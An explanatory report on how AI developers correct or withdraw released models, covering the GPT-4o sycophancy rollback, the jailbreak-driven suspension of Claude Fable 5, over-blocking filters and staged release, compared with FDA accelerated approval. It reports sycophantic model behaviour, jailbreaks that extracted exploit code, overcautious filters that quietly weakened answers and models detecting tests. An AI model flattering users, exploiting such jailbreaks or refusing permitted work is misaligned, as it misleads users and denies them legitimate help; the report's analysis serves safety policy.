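Correcting software is as expensive as changing hardware when each unit needs separate certification or new components, or when users can't work safely until the correction is ready. It can be worse when a bad update reaches everyone at once and disables the means of correcting it. CrowdStrike could have set up staged delivery before its faulty July 2024 update for far less than the failure cost its customers, but staging couldn't help once the computers had crashed. A developer that plans to correct its mistakes after release therefore needs to build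 and test the means of doing so beforehand.

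## How can an AI model be changed or withdrawn after release?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user or stop serving it. The developer can rewrite the model's instructions, restrict who uses it, filter its inputs and outputs, train it further or go back to an older version. Each method fixes only some faults, and none works reliably on copies that other people have downloaded.

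### Eight ways to change or withdraw a model

The speeds in this table are rough and assume that the developer hosts the model.

| Method | Usual speed | What it can repair | What it can't repair | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Hours | Tone and simple habits | Dangerous abilities, determined misuse | Behaviour in ordinary and sensitive conversations |
| Usage limits and account bans | Minutes, once someone detects misuse | Repeated or large-scale misuse | Faults in the model, users who open new accounts | Checks for wrongly banned users |
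| Filters on inputs and outputs | Hours to adjust, weeks to build | Known kinds of harmful request or answer | Unfamiliar attacks | Jailbreak attempts, and legitimate requests that look suspicious |
| Removal of a tool | Hours | Harmful actions that need the tool | Harmful text | Tasks that used the tool, and ways around its absence |
| Further training | Weeks or months | Habits that appear in many situations | Behaviour that nobody has noticed | Nearly all of them |
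| Rollback | About a day | Faults that came with the new version | Faults that the old version shares | The old version with current tools and filters |
| Suspension | Hours | Stops all new use | Harm already done | The correction, before service resumes |
| Retirement | Months, if customers get notice | Ends an old model's faults for good | Users' reliance on the model | The replacement |

The easiest way to change a released model's behaviour is usually to change its instructions. Most AI products put these in a system prompt, a text placed before each conversation, which the developer can rewrite in minutes. But a user may be able to get the model to ignore it. Business customers also often write their own system prompts, so a correction to the prompt in the developer's chatbot may not reach their products.

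Usage limits slow down anyone who needs thousands of answers, such as a fraudster writing personalised messages. They also restrict honest users, and companies compete by relaxing them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would end the limit on text chats for free ChatGPT users. It kept what it calls "abuse guardrails", along with limits on file uploads, images and other tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

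A developer can also restrict suspicious users without banning them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This limits the harm of flagging someone by mistake, such as a security researcher, who would be refused some answers but keep their account.

Removing a tool is a good remedy when the harm depends on that tool. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra needed internet access to attack outside software, so cutting off that access would have blocked those attacks. It would also have stopped a coding agent from downloading software it legitimately needed.

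### Further training

Further training changes the model itself, so it can correct a habit in situations that no instruction or filter covers, but it is slow. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was still working on better tests and stronger safety for users in emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the update that followed on October 3, which drew on advice from more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80% compared with the August 15 version, released seven weeks earlier. Until the update, people in distress were using a model that OpenAI was still working to test properly and make safer.

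OpenAI dated that addendum October 27, more than three weeks after it deployed the update. It reported faster the following summer, publishing *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) on August 6, the day it began giving ChatGPT users new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

Even an ordinary update can require a lot of testing, because training that fixes one fault may cause another. According to the August report, OpenAI tested the new versions for forbidden content, factual errors, health advice and resistance to jailbreaks, and repeated its tests for dangerous capabilities. It ran most safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use that one, and capability tests at the highest, to find the limit of what the models could do.

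Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced in long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI had not seen an increase in bad answers when it tried the update with real users. It released Sol anyway and said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two results differed.

The decision is defensible but leaves some doubt. OpenAI designed the simulated conversations to be difficult and warned that their error rates don't represent normal use. But few real conversations concern self-harm, so a trial with real users must be very large to detect a moderate rise in bad answers. Waiting would also have delayed an improvement in accuracy. Help Net Security reported that in an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol than with the old model.

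OpenAI has continued this practice. In October 2026 it began using GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate report for that month's update of the two models. The page also lists an addendum about a further Luna update, dated October 29.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented rollback of an AI model took place in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI regularly updated the model to improve its personality and helpfulness, but the update of April 24 and 25 made it sycophantic. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model praised almost any idea and that users had seen it support delusions and destructive plans.

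OpenAI explained the failure in two articles. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company updates a model. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the result. Post-training rewards are based on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement.

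The results before launch were mostly good. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour found no problems. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Because such tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI was judging the update partly by the same kind of feedback it had used to train it, and a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the A/B test.

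Several of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that this one felt "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly told them to look for. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test either, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

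OpenAI had carried out the checks it planned, but the plan was inadequate. A simple test for excessive agreement might have stopped the launch.

The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, a quick way to reduce the worst of the behaviour before a more thorough fix. On Monday, April 28, it began returning everyone to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

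OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. It had released this update without an announcement because it expected people to notice little difference. It promised to announce small updates from then on and list their known limitations.

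The new rules address the error directly, but they still depend on judgement, because a company that blocked every launch when one tester felt uneasy would release very little. In August 2026 OpenAI again released an update despite a warning from one kind of test, after a good result from a trial with users. This time it had a specific test for the problem and published the result.

A rollback works only if the developer has kept the old version ready to run. In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers about their emergency preparations, including whether they had tested their ability to return quickly to an earlier model. A rollback also removes any improvements that came with the faulty version. When OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update, users had to wait for the update's fresher data until OpenAI could release it again without the sycophancy.

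### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI found it harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether than to withdraw one update. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged complaints that GPT-5 felt "colder", according to Gill in *OpenAI Fast-Tracks GPT-6 After Rocky GPT-5 Rollout*. He restored GPT-4o for paying users and had GPT-5's tone adjusted, according to the news digest Particle News.

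People had grown used to GPT-4o's manner, and some relied on it for personal advice. In its account of the April rollback, OpenAI had said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A developer that retires such a model for safety reasons may upset the people it wants to protect. If it gives in to their objections, it has to keep maintaining a model it would rather stop offering.

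A replacement model can also be worse in some respects. Particle News reported that researchers at Hugging Face found GPT-5 set fewer boundaries on sensitive prompts than the earlier model o3 and referred users to human help less often. So moving everyone to the newest model won't necessarily make them safer.

OpenAI handled the October 2026 change more gently. It made GPT-6 Sol the main choice for subscribers but kept GPT-5.6 Sol available so they could compare the two, according to Lebanon24's *تغيير كبير ينتظر مستخدمي ChatGPT*. Users could also switch off the new interactive graphics and keep receiving plain text.

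### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models three days after their release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It had given Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could use one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern.

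The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A system for verifying users might have let it keep serving Americans, but the company could not have built one in an evening.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations while it was still negotiating access for its other partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reported.

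Anthropic argued that the original danger was small. It found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration. If that is right, the suspension denied attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, though it said the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong.

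The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that examines requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. It stopped the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but a result for one known technique is weak evidence of how well it would stop attacks nobody has tried yet. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and set up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock.

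The company began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon report justified withdrawing the model.

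### Filters that block legitimate work

The new Fable 5 classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters is likely to reach only low-risk material, because they start blocking well before the dangerous requests.

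When harmful requests are rare, a filter with a wide margin can block many legitimate requests for each extra harmful one it stops. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of legitimate requests. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If the developer makes the filter strict enough to catch 99.9%, and it then wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests, it stops roughly one more harmful request and 40,000 more legitimate ones. The stricter filter could be worthwhile if that extra harmful request might lead to a catastrophe, but it would make little sense for minor offences.

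Customers have repeatedly complained about such filters. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* described developers and researchers whose harmless requests triggered an updated classifier. When Fable 5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Fortune reported.

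Some of Fable 5's restrictions on AI research were also hidden from users. After researchers objected, Anthropic agreed to show users when it sent a flagged request to the weaker Opus 4.8, and to give software developers a reason for each refusal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, two days after launch, to reflect the changed safeguards. A visible refusal is much better for users, who might otherwise mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work.

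Anthropic relaxed the classifiers on its next model, Claude Opus 5, released in July. It claimed in the announcement that they would trigger 85% less often. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 5* that their trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%.

Anthropic tightened the classifiers again for Fable 5.1 in September because that model was better at hacking. The company said it had chosen a wider safety margin while it worked on making the classifiers more accurate. Fable 5.1's classifiers wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

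Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, has similar protections. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that a narrow set of riskier requests goes to a less capable model or gets no answer. It acknowledges that the filters catch some legitimate requests and says the company is working to reduce the number. Starting with strict filters and loosening them later is cautious, since a wrongly refused customer can usually find another way to do the work. A wrong refusal is more harmful to someone trying to fix a security flaw before an attacker finds it.

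Security professionals can apply for exceptions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which asks them to confirm that they have the security controls required for the level of access they want. This reduces over-blocking for organisations that have time to apply, but it doesn't help a volunteer who finds a flaw late at night.

### Open-weight models

After the GPT-4o episode, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model in the same way. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version and ask hosting companies to remove the faulty one, but it can't stop people from running copies they have already downloaded. Users can also remove the model's filters, change its instructions and train it to stop refusing requests.

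Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards in place is not enough. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company couldn't take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in August, along with the study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

For the study, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled and well-funded attacker might, and let it use a web browser for the biology tasks. Even then, it did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it seemed to add slightly to what people could do in biology, without advancing the frontier much.

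The test was sensible because it measured what the model could become if malicious users had it. Its result still depends on the training methods of 2025, and someone may later apply better ones to the same weights. The comparison with other open-weight models also has a weakness. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total danger grows.

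Open weights protect users against sudden withdrawal. A business running a downloaded model in June 2026 would have kept it when the government acted against Fable 5. Outside researchers can also study an open-weight model for as long as they like, without the developer's permission. These benefits exist because the developer can't recall downloaded copies, even if releasing the model was a mistake.

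### What a late fix costs

Testing is a large part of the work of correcting a hosted model, and there is more of it when a developer keeps several versions in service. OpenAI's August 2026 update to Sol and Luna applied only to conversations in ChatGPT, while its Codex coding tool and ChatGPT Work product kept the July versions. A fault shared by all four versions would have needed four corrections, each tested separately.

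Customers also have to retest their products when a model changes. They write instructions to suit a particular model and may write software that expects answers in a particular form, so a new version can break a product even if it is better on average. Letting customers stay on the old version avoids this but keeps that version's faults in use. Customers who had built on Fable 5 did not have that option when it became unavailable on the evening of Friday, June 12. They had to switch to another model or wait. Even after July 1, those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to restore it.

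A new filter can't take back weapon instructions that a model has already given someone. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in general use for about four days, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI restored the old version but didn't estimate how many of them had already acted on the sycophantic version's bad advice.

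## How do medical regulators approve products on unfinished evidence?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medicine for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or better. In return, the manufacturer must run a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails. For medical devices that contain AI, the agency also approves some software changes before the manufacturer has made them.

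### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created the accelerated approval pathway in 1992, after patients' advocates asked for a more flexible standard. Only a small minority of American drugs go through it, according to *Strengthening the FDA’s Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a review by ICER, an institute that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. A drug qualifies only if it treats a serious or life-threatening condition. The agency also considers how severe and rare the condition is, and whether patients have other treatments.

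The company then needs a stand-in measure that responds sooner than the outcome patients care about. A cancer trial may take years to show that a drug prolongs life, but doctors can see much earlier whether tumours shrink. The law requires that such a measure be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company still has to show convincingly that its drug affects the measure, but it remains uncertain whether that effect helps patients.

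These early trials are usually smaller or shorter than those for ordinary approval, so they reveal less about rare side effects. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later confirmed and found that the median early trial had 143 patients. A side effect that affects one patient in 500 has about a 25% chance of appearing at least once in a trial that size.

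After approval, doctors can prescribe the drug while the company runs a confirmatory trial, usually one that randomly assigns patients to the drug or a comparison group. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval into a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the agency may withdraw the approval but isn't legally required to.

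### What became of the cancer approvals

Between 1992 and 2022, the FDA granted 166 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs. Each approval covers one drug for one use, so some drugs received more than one. Tibau and colleagues checked what had happened to these approvals by August 31, 2024.

| Outcome | Approvals | Share | Median time from accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 | 61% | 3.10 years |
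| Withdrawn | 30 | 18% | 3.82 years |
| Still unconfirmed | 34 | 20% | not applicable |

The FDA or the manufacturer had withdrawn about 23% of the approvals with a final outcome. A quarter of the withdrawals took almost eight years or more, much longer than the median. Companies also miss their deadlines. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for finishing their trials.

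Regular approval doesn't always mean patients live longer. Only 34 of the 102 successful confirmatory trials showed improved survival. Many of the others relied on another stand-in measure, such as the time before a cancer grows again.

Approvals took a median of 2.78 years to convert to full approval if the confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA approved the drug, and 5.59 years if it wasn't. Part of that gap arises because a trial that starts before approval has a head start. Companies may also start trials sooner for promising drugs.

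### Early approvals that paid off

Some patients would have died waiting for the confirmatory trial of a drug that worked. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for those aged 65 and over, received cancer drugs under 90 accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimate that early access had given these patients roughly 76,000 more years of life by the end of 2022, or about five months each on average.

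Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for the most common kind of lung cancer. Earlier, imatinib had greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia.

Only 45% of patients received a drug for a use in which it prolonged survival, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, with about $26,000 per year for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. All these numbers are approximate because they come from a model that extends survival curves from clinical trials, but modelling error can't easily explain such large differences between cancers.

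The FDA could not have known in advance which three approvals would matter most, but it had some clues in the drugs' benefit scores. Drugs with low scores at the time of accelerated approval took longer to confirm. A regulator that accepted only high-scoring drugs would have avoided some failures, but might also have rejected a drug whose value appeared only in the larger trial.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women between 1999 and 2002, those given the hormone were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks than those given a placebo. The trial did not show that babies in the hormone group were healthier.

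The FDA hesitated over this evidence for years. In 2006 its outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for the baby's health. They also noticed that 55% of the women on placebo had given birth early, compared with the roughly 37% researchers would have expected, so the drug might have looked good only because the placebo group did unusually badly. The agency changed its position after new research showed that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks faced more complications than full-term babies. It granted accelerated approval in February 2011.

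The confirmatory trial took from 2009 to 2018. American women became harder to recruit once Makena was on sale, since they could get the drug without risking a placebo. The company then recruited in other countries, and 61% of the 1,708 participants came from Russia and Ukraine. The FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), written by the agency's drug centre, gives the results.

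| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11% | 12% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Makena had failed to improve babies' health or affect the stand-in measure. In October 2020, the drug centre proposed withdrawing it. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which the agency granted in August 2021 and held in October 2022. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes a year of preparation, which included settling disputes over document requests and developing questions for the advisory panel.

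Covis Pharma, which owned Makena by then, accepted that the trial had not confirmed the benefit. It argued that the foreign participants had a lower risk of premature birth than the Americans in the first trial. It wanted the drug to stay available to high-risk women while the company ran another study. It warned that these women would otherwise have no approved treatment, or would turn to versions that pharmacies mixed under looser manufacturing rules.

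Covis also cited Iressa, a lung cancer drug that had stayed on sale after a failed confirmatory trial. The manufacturer eventually withdrew Iressa, but later research found that it helped patients whose tumours had a particular mutation, and the FDA approved it again for them. The agency's statisticians looked in both Makena trials for a group of women the drug helped, but didn't find one.

The drug centre estimated that another trial would take at least ten years, and thought it could not be done in the United States while doctors could prescribe Makena. The panel's patient representative said she would find a way to get the drug if it were on the market, which supports that view. But another panel member feared that women would be reluctant to join a trial of a drug the FDA had just rejected.

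The panel agreed 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit and voted 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on sale during a new study. Several members stressed that nobody had proved the drug useless, and one statistician said "we just don't know". The decision depended on whether women should keep taking a drug with known risks, including blood clots, when there was no longer evidence of any benefit.

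The FDA withdrew approval of Makena and eight applications for generic versions on April 6, 2023, according to FDA (2023). It refused the company's request to delay the effective date, BioPharma Dive reported. The withdrawal came twelve years after the drug's approval and two and a half years after the agency proposed withdrawing it. Fortune (2023) called this the first time the FDA had forced a drug approved on unfinished evidence off the market, although the agency had previously removed one use of the cancer drug Avastin against its manufacturer's wishes. The FDA acknowledged that doctors and pharmacies still had supplies of Makena at the time.

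### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. The change came too late to apply to the Makena case. The agency had already started asking some companies to have trials under way before approval, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*.

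The FDA can also set enrolment targets and a completion date for the trial. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA plans to do so no later than the day of approval. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days. If a company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug.

*Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a non-binding FDA draft, describes when the agency will generally count a trial as under way. The completion date must be realistic and prompt, the company's progress must give good reason to expect that it will meet the date, and the trial must have started enrolling patients. The FDA may make exceptions for some rare diseases, or when a trial has to wait for an outbreak of an infection. By May 2026 the FDA had not published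 final guidance on the wider accelerated approval programme, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

Requiring an early start would not have prevented the delay with Makena, whose confirmatory trial had started two years before approval. A stricter option in the draft would have helped more. If the FDA expects patients to avoid or leave a trial once they can buy the drug, it may insist that the company enrol all the trial's participants before approval. That protects the trial but makes other patients wait longer for the drug.

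### Changes approved in advance

Manufacturers of medical AI may want to retrain their software every few months, but under the usual rules a significant change can require a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its first application, so that the FDA can authorise them all at once. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that these plans may be particularly useful for AI devices that manufacturers expect to evolve. The FDA issued final guidance on the plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

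Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has three parts. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their expected effects. It can then make a listed change without another application if it follows the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission.

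Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and it wants to retrain the software for new brands of scanner. The company's plan might require the new version to find at least 90% of strokes in scans it was not trained on, with no increase in false alarms. If the new version fails, the company has to keep the old one in use. Retraining the software to find tumours as well would be outside the plan, because the FDA has never assessed it for that purpose.

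The plan should also set the size of the test. If the software finds 184 of 200 strokes, its measured success rate is 92%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 95%. If it finds 920 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 90% to 93%. A company that chose the number of scans after seeing the first results could stop testing as soon as the results looked good.

### What AI developers could borrow

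A developer of a general AI model could name each unfinished test at release and give a date for its result. In April 2025 Google described the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as "forthcoming", so customers could not tell when it was late. Under a rule like the FDA's, Google would have had to agree to a deadline and report its progress until it published the card. The developer should also state in advance which result would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model.

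Somebody outside the company needs the power to enforce this and clear grounds for using it. The US government's action against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 took effect within hours, but officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify it. The FDA had clear grounds for withdrawing Makena but took 30 months to do so. A regulator could act quickly and fairly by suspending a model first and holding the hearing soon afterwards, though a mistaken suspension would still be expensive for customers.

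Predetermined change plans would suit narrow updates to AI models, such as adjusting a filter. They would work less well for further training, which can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so a plan that only required testing them separately would have allowed the update.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

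The FDA approves drugs for particular uses. On September 30, 2026, it withdrew the cancer drug Zepzelca's accelerated approval for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a trial had not shown longer survival. The drug remained approved as a maintenance treatment in combination with another drug (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). A general AI model has no fixed list of uses. The same model may write code, give health advice and help someone plan a crime, and a regulator can't easily withdraw it for just one of these.

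Medical trials count outcomes, such as premature birth, that are known for most patients within a set period. The worst harms from AI may be too rare to show up in a trial of ordinary size. Many victims of misuse would not be users, so they would not be in the trial and would not have agreed to the risk. A patient who takes an unproven cancer drug mostly risks their own health, and often has few alternatives.

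Finally, unlike Makena, an AI model faces people who are trying to make it fail. They can study its safeguards and share a successful jailbreak with thousands of others, so a failure rate measured last month may be badly out of date. The model may also detect that it is being tested, whereas the women in Makena's confirmatory trial didn't know whether they were receiving the drug.

AI developers also replace their products much faster than drug companies do. The benefit of a typical cancer drug with accelerated approval took about three years to confirm, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5. Tests of an AI model would have to be finished within weeks, or the results would arrive after most customers had moved to a version that nobody had tested in the same way.

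## How does staged release of an AI model work?

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and widens access in steps, deciding at each step whether to continue. If the model has a serious fault, fewer people encounter it, and the developer can learn from real use before the next step. The early steps can also give security teams time to fix flaws in their software before attackers get a model that can find them.

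### Six stages and the evidence for each

Developers often skip or merge stages, and most of the strongest models never reach the last one. The table lists what a careful developer would want before opening each stage.

| Stage | Who gets the model | Evidence that should open it |
|---|---|---|
| In-house use | The developer's staff and automated agents | Tests for unauthorised actions, a sealed test environment that experts have tried to break out of, working monitors |
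| Outside testers | Government institutes and specialist firms | In-house results on dangerous abilities, secure access for the testers |
| Vetted partners | Selected organisations, often security teams | Outside testers' results, identity checks, limits on sharing |
| Paying customers | Businesses and subscribers | Safeguards that hold against determined attackers, findings from partners' use, a rehearsed rollback |
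| Everyone | Anyone, including users of free accounts | Low rates of harm among paying customers, protection for children and people in distress, monitors that can handle the volume |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone, permanently | Tests of the model without its safeguards and after further training by a skilled attacker |

While only the developer's staff can use a model, the main dangers are the model's own actions, theft of the model and misuse by staff. Releasing it to paying customers adds users the developer has never vetted, although payment details help it trace some of them. Free access adds users who can more easily replace a banned account. A good safety record in hosted use is weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe, because users can then strip out the safeguards that produced that record.

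### GPT-2 in 2019

The practice goes back to GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August. In November it published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

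At each of these steps, OpenAI released the weights of a larger model to everyone. It could have stopped at any point, but it couldn't take back a version it had already published, and it had few ways of seeing what people did with their copies, so its lack of evidence of misuse was only mildly reassuring. Developers that host their own models can instead widen access to a single model in steps and watch how people use it.

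### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic began with a long partner stage for Claude Mythos Preview, because it thought the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. On April 7, 2026, it opened the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* described the aim as giving defenders a head start.

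By June 2, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join once they met the company's security requirements, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need tools this strong.

Anthropic also said that verifying, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. The number of flaws found is therefore weak evidence that defenders were ready for wider access. The number fixed would be a better guide, because attackers can still exploit a known flaw until it is patched.

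In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards. It had not yet built these, and it knew of no other developer that had. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, along with some attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

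Anthropic took more than a week to build Fable's safeguards. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private firms had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic may have meant on June 2 that it still lacked safeguards precise enough to avoid interfering with legitimate work, as Fable's often did. Even so, few readers of that announcement would have expected a public release seven days later.

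The government suspended the model in June, and it returned in July. Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. According to the technology site TecAdmin (2026), Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2 but is open only to organisations that pass a verification programme for cybersecurity or life sciences, and to some business customers through a security product.

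Partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got a comparable model. There is no public record of a similar interval for version 5.2. Anthropic still restricts what unverified users can do, but it no longer seems to learn from a small group of users before releasing a model widely.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first check on Astra was behavioural testing, which it required before in-house use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its systems more strictly and monitored everything its agents did, including their written reasoning.

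On September 3, 2026, OpenAI opened Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, and promised paying customers access within days. It planned to release Astra's strongest hacking abilities separately, first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

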